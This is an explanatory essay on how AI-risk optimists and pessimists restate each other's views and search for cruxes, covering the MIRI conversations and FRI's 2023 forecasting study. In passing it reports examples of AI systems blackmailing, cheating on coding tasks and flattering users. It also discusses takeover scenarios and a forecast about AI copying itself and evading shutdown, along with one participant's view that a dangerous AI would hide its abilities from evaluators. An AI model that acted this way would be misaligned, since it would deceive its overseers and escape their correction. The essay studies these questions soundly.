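In late 2021, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began publishing long online conversations between its researchers and people who were less pessimistic. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts almost unedited, so they include failed attempts to restate the other side's views that a polished debate would leave out. Nearly everyone took the risk from AI seriously, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment).

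The series ran from 5 September to late November and began with a conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Yudkowsky opened by saying he hoped they could resolve the whole issue that day. They spent much of their time on "pivotal acts", Yudkowsky's term for actions that developers could take with their AI to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world.

Afterwards, Ngo wrote a summary for Yudkowsky to check. He first wrote that Yudkowsky thought "our alignment techniques will not be good enough" to build an AI that could perform such an act safely. Yudkowsky objected that this meant giving up. Ngo then wrote that the techniques would be very far from adequate, but Yudkowsky objected again because the word "will" still made failure sound inevitable. He meant that people would fail if they carried on roughly as they were. Ngo asked whether adding "on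 our current trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

A blind panel of concerned judges would probably have passed the first version, since many people on that side talk that way. The correction still matters because someone who thinks failure is the likely result of current plans has good reason to recommend different ones, which would be pointless if failure were certain. The person who holds a view can catch this kind of mistake more easily than a panel can.

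The holder of a view can also judge a summary of it much more harshly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate for his newsletter. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reproduces the emails. The draft introduced Yudkowsky's case as "his main argument". Yudkowsky replied, "I request that people stop describing things as my 'main argument'" unless he had called them that himself. He explained that he had chosen these answers for Ngo and would have emphasised other things to someone with different questions.

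Shah then asked, in effect, whether the argument was a crux. He wanted to know whether refuting it would make a big difference to Yudkowsky's overall view, or hardly any because it was one of several independent arguments. Shah offered to write "his argument in this particular dialogue" instead if Yudkowsky couldn't say. The published summary, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), uses almost exactly that wording. It is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's mind.

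Yudkowsky disliked the question because, as he told Ngo, removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Suppose, for illustration, that there are seven independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 99.2%. Ruling out any one of them lowers this only to 98.4%, and ruling out five still leaves 75%, so none of the seven is a crux. Concerned people often describe their case as a series of steps that must all hold, but to someone who thinks like Yudkowsky, a skeptic who refutes one argument at a time will seem to achieve almost nothing.

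Shah's draft contained other mistakes. Yudkowsky said he would never restate one of his opinions by saying there was "no 'agent'" that wanted a goal. He also denied that one of Ngo's proposals was "plausible", a word Shah had taken from Yudkowsky's description of it as one of the more plausible miracles. Ngo asked Shah to drop the term "narrow AI", and rejected a sentence that made him sound confident that people would not use limited AI systems to do something disastrous. Shah needed this many corrections even though he knew the field well and was trying hard to be fair to both sides, so a skeptic who gets a few details of Yudkowsky's view wrong has not necessarily misunderstood it.

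### Predicting what an opponent will say

In their second session, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried something closer to an ITT. Ngo asked why an AI could not produce good plans without searching for whatever actions best achieve some goal, the process Yudkowsky considers dangerous. Before answering, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his reply.

Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would make an argument about training, that an AI trained on ratings of its plans may learn to make plans that get high ratings rather than good plans. Yudkowsky recognised the argument and restated it in his own terms, but he gave a different answer. He said that the danger lies in the task itself, because a plan that works has to steer the world towards a particular outcome, however the system came up with it. He compared asking for a planner that doesn't do this to asking for water that isn't wet.

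Ngo produced an argument that many concerned people would make, and he could easily have passed with judges from that camp. But he failed to predict what this particular person would say about a question they had been discussing all day. An organiser could use the same method to check whether two individuals understand each other. Each writes down a prediction before the other answers, and both then look at where the prediction went wrong. This takes a minute per question and shows immediately whether the prediction was right, and politeness can't affect the result as long as both write first.

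Most of the restating in these conversations went one way. Yudkowsky began a later session by describing, in one sentence, how Ngo thought he was wrong, and Ngo replied "Right." But Ngo noted afterwards that he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views", and he wrote a separate document to set out his own. If the two had tried to pass for each other at that point, Yudkowsky would have had less information about Ngo's views than Ngo had about his.

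### Cruxes in the conversations

Ngo thought that before AI becomes able to take over the world, it might make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought that any AI that could do so would already be extremely dangerous, and Ngo said early on that this seemed to be a crux for him.

Ngo then asked Yudkowsky whether he had a related crux, namely whether developers could build an AI that understands the world much better than people do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky said that he would learn "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him such an AI. This seems to have been a crux for him, but he didn't say how much seeing such an AI would lower his estimate of the danger.

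Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a test of their disagreement when they discussed mathematics. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky agreed that a fairly shallow system might prove something just out of human reach, such as the abc conjecture in number theory, and said his view of intelligence allowed for this. But he didn't think such a system would have much in common with one that could solve alignment. A machine proof of the abc conjecture would therefore not have settled their disagreement.

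In his draft, Shah wished they had spent longer on whether limited AI systems could do useful alignment research, which seemed to him "a major crux". He expected AI to improve by gradually accumulating better rules of thumb, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change to a different kind of reasoning.

In a public discussion after the debate, Ngo wanted to see impressive predictions that Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong standard for his theory. He said that people can expect Newton's theory of gravity to predict an unseen planet, but that nobody trusts arithmetic or probability theory for that reason. Ngo replied that he could not look inside Yudkowsky's head, so he needed some way to tell whether the theory was a clear idea or an evocative metaphor. He also complained that Yudkowsky had attributed his request to a naive respect for scientific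 rules, and said he was "making a more interesting error than that".

Ngo's request seems reasonable. People trust arithmetic because anyone can check the steps, whereas Yudkowsky said he had not found a way to teach other people to see the pattern he saw. But a lack of early predictions doesn't show that the theory is false, and Ngo did not claim that it did.

Other participants also complained of being misread. Yudkowsky had criticised a report that forecasts advanced AI by comparing the computing power of machines with that of brains and evolution. According to MIRI's overview, Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had produced the report, replied that it was meant to give a soft upper limit on how long AI would take rather than a best guess.

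### A forecast that came due

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. As MIRI summarises the debate, Christiano thought that developers could reach it by steadily scaling up systems like GPT-3, and that its effects would grow gradually and predictably over decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build it, and that once someone did, it would quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

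This disagreement was hard to test because Yudkowsky and Christiano expected much the same for the next few years. In November 2021 they found one difference they could test, over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%.

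In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had considered this result only about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should only double the odds that his way of forecasting is better. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster would move from 50% to about 67% on Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, that person would have moved only to about 48%, because both men had expected that.

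It is also unclear how much evidence the result provides about sudden progress. A Google DeepMind system had come within one point of a gold medal the year before, so AI seems to have reached this standard in steps. Christiano may have been right that progress is gradual but wrong about its speed. The forecast also wasn't about catastrophe, so neither man would have to change his estimate of that risk because of the result.

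Even so, this is the only disagreement in the conversations described here that events later settled at a date fixed in advance. This was possible because both men gave numbers for the same event. Their longer arguments about the nature of intelligence produced nothing as easy to check.

### Arguing as Robin Hanson

In 2024, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and is concerned about AI risk, prepared to debate the economist Robin Hanson by recording an episode in which he argued as Hanson. Hanson is one of the longest-standing skeptics of AI risk. He reasons mainly from the history of economic growth and from how people already control large organisations.

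This is one of the few times that anyone in the AI risk debate has deliberately performed an ITT, but it was a rehearsal rather than a test. Listeners knew who was speaking and had no recording of the real Hanson to compare. Hanson does not appear to have graded the performance, and the debate that followed could not replace grading, because a guest corrects the mistakes that come up, which may not include the ones the host made in rehearsal. The host could easily have sent Hanson a transcript and asked him to mark every sentence he would not have said.

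In a written exchange the year before, Shapira had graded Hanson on the ITT. He passed Hanson's summary of the concerned view but thought that two other passages failed. In one, Hanson brought up the many wrong predictions that machines were about to take most people's jobs. Shapira replied that concerned people don't regard this as evidence either way, because they worry about systems that reach a threshold near human ability, and past machines were nowhere near it. In the other, Hanson mentioned arguments that rest on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Shapira said that concerned people usually estimate the chance to be at least 5%, which is not tiny.

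Hanson could therefore state the conclusion correctly and still be wrong about which facts the people who hold it consider relevant, which is a good reason to test the two separately. The grade is weak evidence, though, because it came from a single judge who knew who wrote the text and was arguing against it at the time.

Shapira also thought that most of Hanson's post didn't address his own crux, which was whether a piece of software could rapidly become so capable that ordinary ways of controlling it stopped working. Hanson had written about controlling organisations in a world where this had not happened. One reader suggested that Hanson was trying to persuade the average academic or engineer, not Yudkowsky. If so, leaving out Shapira's crux doesn't show that Hanson misunderstood the other side, since an argument that works on undecided readers may not address an opponent's cruxes.

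### A statement that both sides signed

In April 2025, two groups published very different accounts of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their later guide, on the site AI as Normal Technology, has sections on why a middle ground is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

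That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They and Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of what everyone agreed on, and both sides rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

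This is the strongest accepted restatement in any of these cases, because the people whose views it describes edited and signed it themselves. It lists 11 points of agreement, several of them about policy. For example, both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, and that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

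The signatories come close to naming a crux, though they don't use the word. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until around the time strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. The *AI 2027* signatories name no such condition for their own view and say only that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the next decade.

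Like Ann and Ben's candidate about AI taking permanent control of the world, this crux is almost the original question. The more useful disagreement is about why strong AGI will or won't arrive soon. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system has to learn from use in the real world, which takes time however clever its designers are. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself by doing AI research. When a reader of the statement asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, the signatories said they were working together on measurements to help tell the two futures apart.

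The two sides will need new measurements, because if both expect the same scores on the existing tests, seeing those scores gives neither a reason to change its mind. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028, AI systems would outscore human experts on all the standard tests that AI companies were then reporting. *AI 2027* treats some of those tests as important evidence that AI is close to automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are weak evidence that a system can do the actual job, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

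Some of the agreement also depended on when they wrote it. All of them expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". In November 2025 Kokotajlo gave even odds of its arriving by 2030, but in April his date had been 2028, so he could hardly have signed that forecast then. Over the same seven months, Lifland's date moved from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. An organiser who gets opponents to sign a joint forecast should record each person's own numbers next to it, since a shift of a year or two can end the agreement without anyone changing their general view.

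More recent attempts have looked for common ground in other ways. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the RAND Corporation, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems and the world's powers are stable enough to make this possible. Opponents in these debates might well accept both conditions, but they did not write and sign the list themselves.

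### No single text to answer

Two weeks after the joint statement, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, replied to people who say that what they are building will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard case.

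Barnett and colleagues restate the book's main claim: AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences fundamentally alien to ours, and once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They then go through the book's six examples of AI systems behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. They argue that all six are recognisably human failings and therefore count against the theory.

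One commenter on the essay called the part about alien preferences a red herring, arguing that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous because people want different things and many are selfish. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares had made the argument about alien preferences, but wished that the Mechanize founders had strengthened it before refuting it.

The founders' restatement may therefore be accurate for the book and still miss what other concerned people believe. The commenter wanted a steelman, while the founders wanted to answer something a real person had written. Both aims are reasonable. But if the concerned side has no agreed text, a critic who answers one version will hear from people who hold another, and anyone running an ITT has to specify whose view it tests before they can fairly fail a participant.

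S.K. wrote *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* as a reply inserted between the paragraphs of the original essay. The Mechanize founders had said that the book lacks clear premises, so S.K. summarised each chapter in a few sentences. According to this summary, an AI's goals will at best match what its training happened to reward, not what its developers intended. S.K. also denied that current failures are all human ones, citing a version of ChatGPT that became preoccupied with spirals and got its users to post about them.

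The most important disagreement is about what the theory predicts. Millions of people use AI every day, and Barnett and colleagues say that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people would often have caught these systems plotting to kill us. S.K. replied that the theory predicts good behaviour from weak systems, because no existing AI can survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying.

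The Mechanize founders could answer that this supports their argument, because a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour by today's systems can't draw support from either. That is a fair criticism of anyone who counts every misbehaving chatbot as confirmation and every well-behaved one as irrelevant. But the founders also can't use the good behaviour of weak systems as evidence against a theory that predicts it. They would first have to find out what the other side expects to see, and before publishing they could have asked a few people who accept the book's argument.

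The essay does contain a good candidate for a crux. The founders think AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over, so developers will have time to notice problems and fix them. If they came to believe AI would jump straight from harmless to unstoppable, they would presumably be much more worried.

Whether AI advances gradually does not seem to be a crux for Yudkowsky and Soares, although it looks like the obvious double crux between the two sides and kept coming up in the MIRI conversations. They compare AI to captive dragons and say it would matter little whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because they would roast their owners once fully grown. Nor is it a simple crux in *AI 2027*, which predicts that progress will be continuous and still accelerate enough to transform the world. So a skeptic could win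 the argument about gradual progress completely, and at least some concerned people would be just as worried. A better question for them would be whether developers can learn from the failures of weak systems how strong ones will behave.

Each side also objected to how the other described it. The founders said that Yudkowsky and Soares resemble theologians more than scientists, since they reason about beings that don't exist and offer only salvation or doom. One commenter answered that some risks can only be argued for by logic until very capable systems exist, and that asking for data in response is silly. A MIRI researcher objected to another common charge, that MIRI's case depended on AI being bad at understanding language. The researcher said that MIRI had often argued the opposite over more than 15 years, and that it worried about whether an AI would have the right goals, however well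 it understood what people said.

### What people call a crux

AI risk debaters often use "crux" for anything they consider important, whether or not it would change their mind. One person wrote that their crux was the "scaling laws" of a new way of training reasoning models, which is a research topic rather than a claim someone can believe or reject. Another offered to summarise "the main cruxes" of their counterargument, meaning its main points. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a "big ol' crux" about whether doing something less dangerous with AI could save the world, and explained that many other people got their optimism from this idea.

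The Unjournal, a group that organises public reviews of research, has compiled the *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*. It lists about 39 posts from two online forums, written between April 2024 and April 2026, in which the author gives a crux or says what would change their mind. Someone preparing a double crux could look there for candidates. But the list groups cruxes with "hinge beliefs" and with open questions that hold up research. Each author also states only their own views, so an entry is at most half of a double crux.

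Loose use of the word "crux" does little harm in conversation, but it causes trouble when someone reports that two sides "found the crux" and a reader assumes that resolving it would end the disagreement. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi avoids some of this trouble by saying at the start what depends on the answer. Tsvi thinks that people trying to reduce the risk put too much effort into plans that only help if human-level AI arrives within ten years, and wants to show that it is not extremely likely to arrive that soon. Readers can therefore see what ought to change if either participant is persuaded, even though both are already worried about AI.

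In all these cases, people restated views far more often than they tested the restatements. People corrected summaries of their own views in the MIRI conversations and approved the joint statement, but nobody used blind judges or compared an imitator with a baseline. The debaters also named many possible cruxes but didn't give the conditional probabilities that would show whether those beliefs mattered to both sides. People who changed their minds usually did so on a side issue, as when Constantin accepted the value of informal work. Formal, scored exercises are rare in this debate. The main exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which concerned and skeptical forecasters put numbers on their proposed cruxes.

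## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned and skeptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 concerned and 11 skeptical participants to find out why they disagreed. The participants summarised each other's views and looked for shared cruxes, so the study has elements of both exercises. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI published in March 2024. A peer-reviewed version, which reports two studies, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

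### The tournament that came first

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts on these subjects and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

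Some readers thought the skeptics had not understood the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction before, and he doubted that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, found fault with both sides. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that, after so long on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

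FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test these complaints.

### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, so FRI had chosen people who remained unconvinced after months of argument. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance at 10% or higher. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants.

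The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is strict enough to exclude a scenario in which AI took control of the world but kept a few million people alive.

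The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median skeptic spent 80. Before it began, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century*, and most of the skeptics later attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar introduction to skeptical arguments for the concerned participants. The study is therefore a better test of whether skeptics change their minds after hearing the opposing arguments than of whether concerned people do.

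Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The discussion continued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, using the same formula as Ann and Ben.

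This calculation also exposes contradictions. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also say that an event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 5%, because 10% of 5% is already 0.5%. FRI asked people to correct such answers and discarded only 13 of 647 sets, six because they were still contradictory and seven because they implied that catastrophe was certain or impossible.

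### How far the forecasts moved

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% because of one participant's reaction to events outside the project. This participant was at the median at the start and at the end, and the median would have stayed at 25% if their forecast had. They lowered it because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Two other concerned participants lowered their forecasts for similar reasons, one from 60% to 30% and the other from 21% to 18%.

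Three more of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. One went from 65% to 55% after the discussions made it seem more likely that AI could take over without killing everyone soon afterwards. Another had found evidence that early humans were less to blame for the extinction of related species than the participant had thought. The third gave no reason. Nobody in the group raised their forecast.

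Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's forecast rose only because they had mistyped their first answer. One skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. Another became more worried about instrumental convergence after talking to a fellow participant, but later lowered their forecast below its original level because they expected regulation to slow AI down.

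The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without taking part, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed. The participants' explanations suggest the discussions contributed little.

### Two ways to measure a crux

Ann and Ben tested a crux by swapping probabilities. FRI used two other measures, which take into account how likely each answer is.

The first is value of information, or how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks that a certain event has a 35% chance of happening, and that the risk would be 28% if it did, which implies about 15.7% if it didn't. The distance between her old probability, p, and her new one, q, is

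D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The value of information is the average distance, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C)

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's two distances are about 0.00797 and 0.00266, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI compares it with the value of being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is about 0.217 for someone at 20%. Alice's question therefore has about 2% of the value of knowing the outcome.

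By this measure, the best of FRI's questions for each participant was 5.3% as informative as a perfect answer for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. These scores are about a third of those for Ann and Ben's invented crux, which would have scored about 16% for Ann and 32% for Ben, in the version where he puts the risk at 3.9%.

A skeptic's low forecast also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. One skeptic noticed a related problem during a call. They thought events over the next seven years had about an even chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised this might mean their forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. An organiser could ask every participant how likely their forecast is to change,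 and in which direction.

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much two people disagree now minus how much they would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. If it is positive, they can expect to end up closer together, and if negative, further apart. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairs of one concerned and one skeptical participant.

### The best shared crux

The strongest shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar independent evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of this question were together the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and deploys better AI software without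 being asked, was best for only seven.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pair they call Yael and Blake, who were in the middle of the 121 pairs on this question.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if found | Catastrophe, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
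| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found these abilities, Yael and Blake would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, the two would disagree less. FRI combined their probabilities for the finding into a single figure of about 22%. With that weighting, the average gap afterwards is about 21.7 percentage points, which is one point smaller than today's. On the logarithmic scale that FRI uses, the reduction is 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7 points, which gives a slightly larger drop of 1.2 points.)

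Even this small reduction depends on whose probability of the finding we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't coherently expect the answer to lower her own forecast on average, and Blake's barely moves. With Blake's 15%, the average gap falls to 20.9 points. So the predicted narrowing comes almost entirely from Blake's belief that Yael overestimates the chance of the finding.

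Other skeptics would have moved much further than Blake. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% (an appendix gives 0.25%). Two would have gone to 5%. One of them, called Kim, feared that a single mistake could release an AI virus that nobody could track down. But most skeptics thought the finding so unlikely that these larger shifts added little to its value.

Such a finding would have made most of the concerned participants more worried, but one, called Ume, would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system would be foolish to reveal these abilities to its testers before it could win, so a system that did reveal them would probably be safe. Another concerned participant thought the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job well.

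Some skeptics also distrusted the evaluators. One argued that safety organisations had a strong incentive to conclude that an AI had technically met the criteria. Blake, too, said the question was partly about whether testers could push a system into behaviour that looked alarming, and that 15% would have been far too high for an AI doing all this unprompted in the real world.

The question remains open until 31 December 2030. A positive answer requires all three abilities, demonstrated in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. Evidence that an AI could copy itself but not resist being shut down would not be enough. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to establish what most of them believed. A new exercise that uses this crux would be better if both sides agreed beforehand on which evaluators they trust.

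### What each side wanted to know

Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five alignment researchers would have halved their estimates by then. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, most of whom took part in the arguments with or alongside Yudkowsky described earlier.

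These questions score well because people expect their most trusted colleagues to change their minds for good reasons. But the questions don't specify those reasons, so the two sides have nothing to investigate. The other side may also ignore the answer. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. One skeptic explained that these researchers think very differently, and that if they couldn't persuade him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

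This was the question most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. Riley, a concerned participant, would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay near zero either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the gap between Riley and Claire would on average grow from 30 to about 33 points.

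The other leading cruxes had little in common either. The concerned forecasters' cruxes were progress in alignment and the risk of a major war. The skeptics' were whether technologies capable of killing everyone would exist and whether an AI would interfere in an election on its own initiative. If experts chosen by the concerned side endorsed a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median skeptic's would be 0.1%.

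Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release. Bad wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups cared about instrumental convergence, but one question required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it, and a participant called Wesley complained that his answer depended entirely on who was judging.

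Participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply for the risk from AI. One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the skeptical group, and the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no effect. Vincent, who was concerned, would have raised his estimate of the risk to 60%, because an AI that could transform the economy could probably also do great harm. Stella, also concerned, would have lowered hers to 1%. She had noticed that the definition of growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she thought growth this fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

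Participants also forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the remaining Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group expected the outcome to change their estimates of AI risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively.

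In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer. But across 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records so far give neither group a strong reason to defer to the other.

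### How stable the answers were

Conditional forecasts are difficult, and one in the study was worryingly unstable. Participants twice estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the disasters went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Even after an hour, one concerned participant said 90% and another 6%.

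People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered theirs during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI. An organiser who asks for conditional probabilities should therefore ask twice, some days apart, before announcing that a pair has found its crux.

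The small groups add to the uncertainty. FRI repeatedly resampled the 11 participants on each side to test whether the ranking of questions was stable. The concerned group's top questions usually stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the order of most questions was largely noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples.

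### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The outcomes were human extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and average well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
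| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The skeptics' 30% in the last row includes misery and partial collapse, and FRI did not ask about extinction alone over a thousand years, so the row does not show agreement that AI will probably not destroy humanity but might well do so eventually. The new question widened the range of outcomes and lengthened the period, and these changes had different effects. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median was about 170 times the skeptical one at the end of the study. For the wider range of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 27 instead of 20. The gap narrowed to 10 points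 only with the longer period.

The two sides seem to disagree about timing. The concerned gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might take a very long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned gave it 4%.

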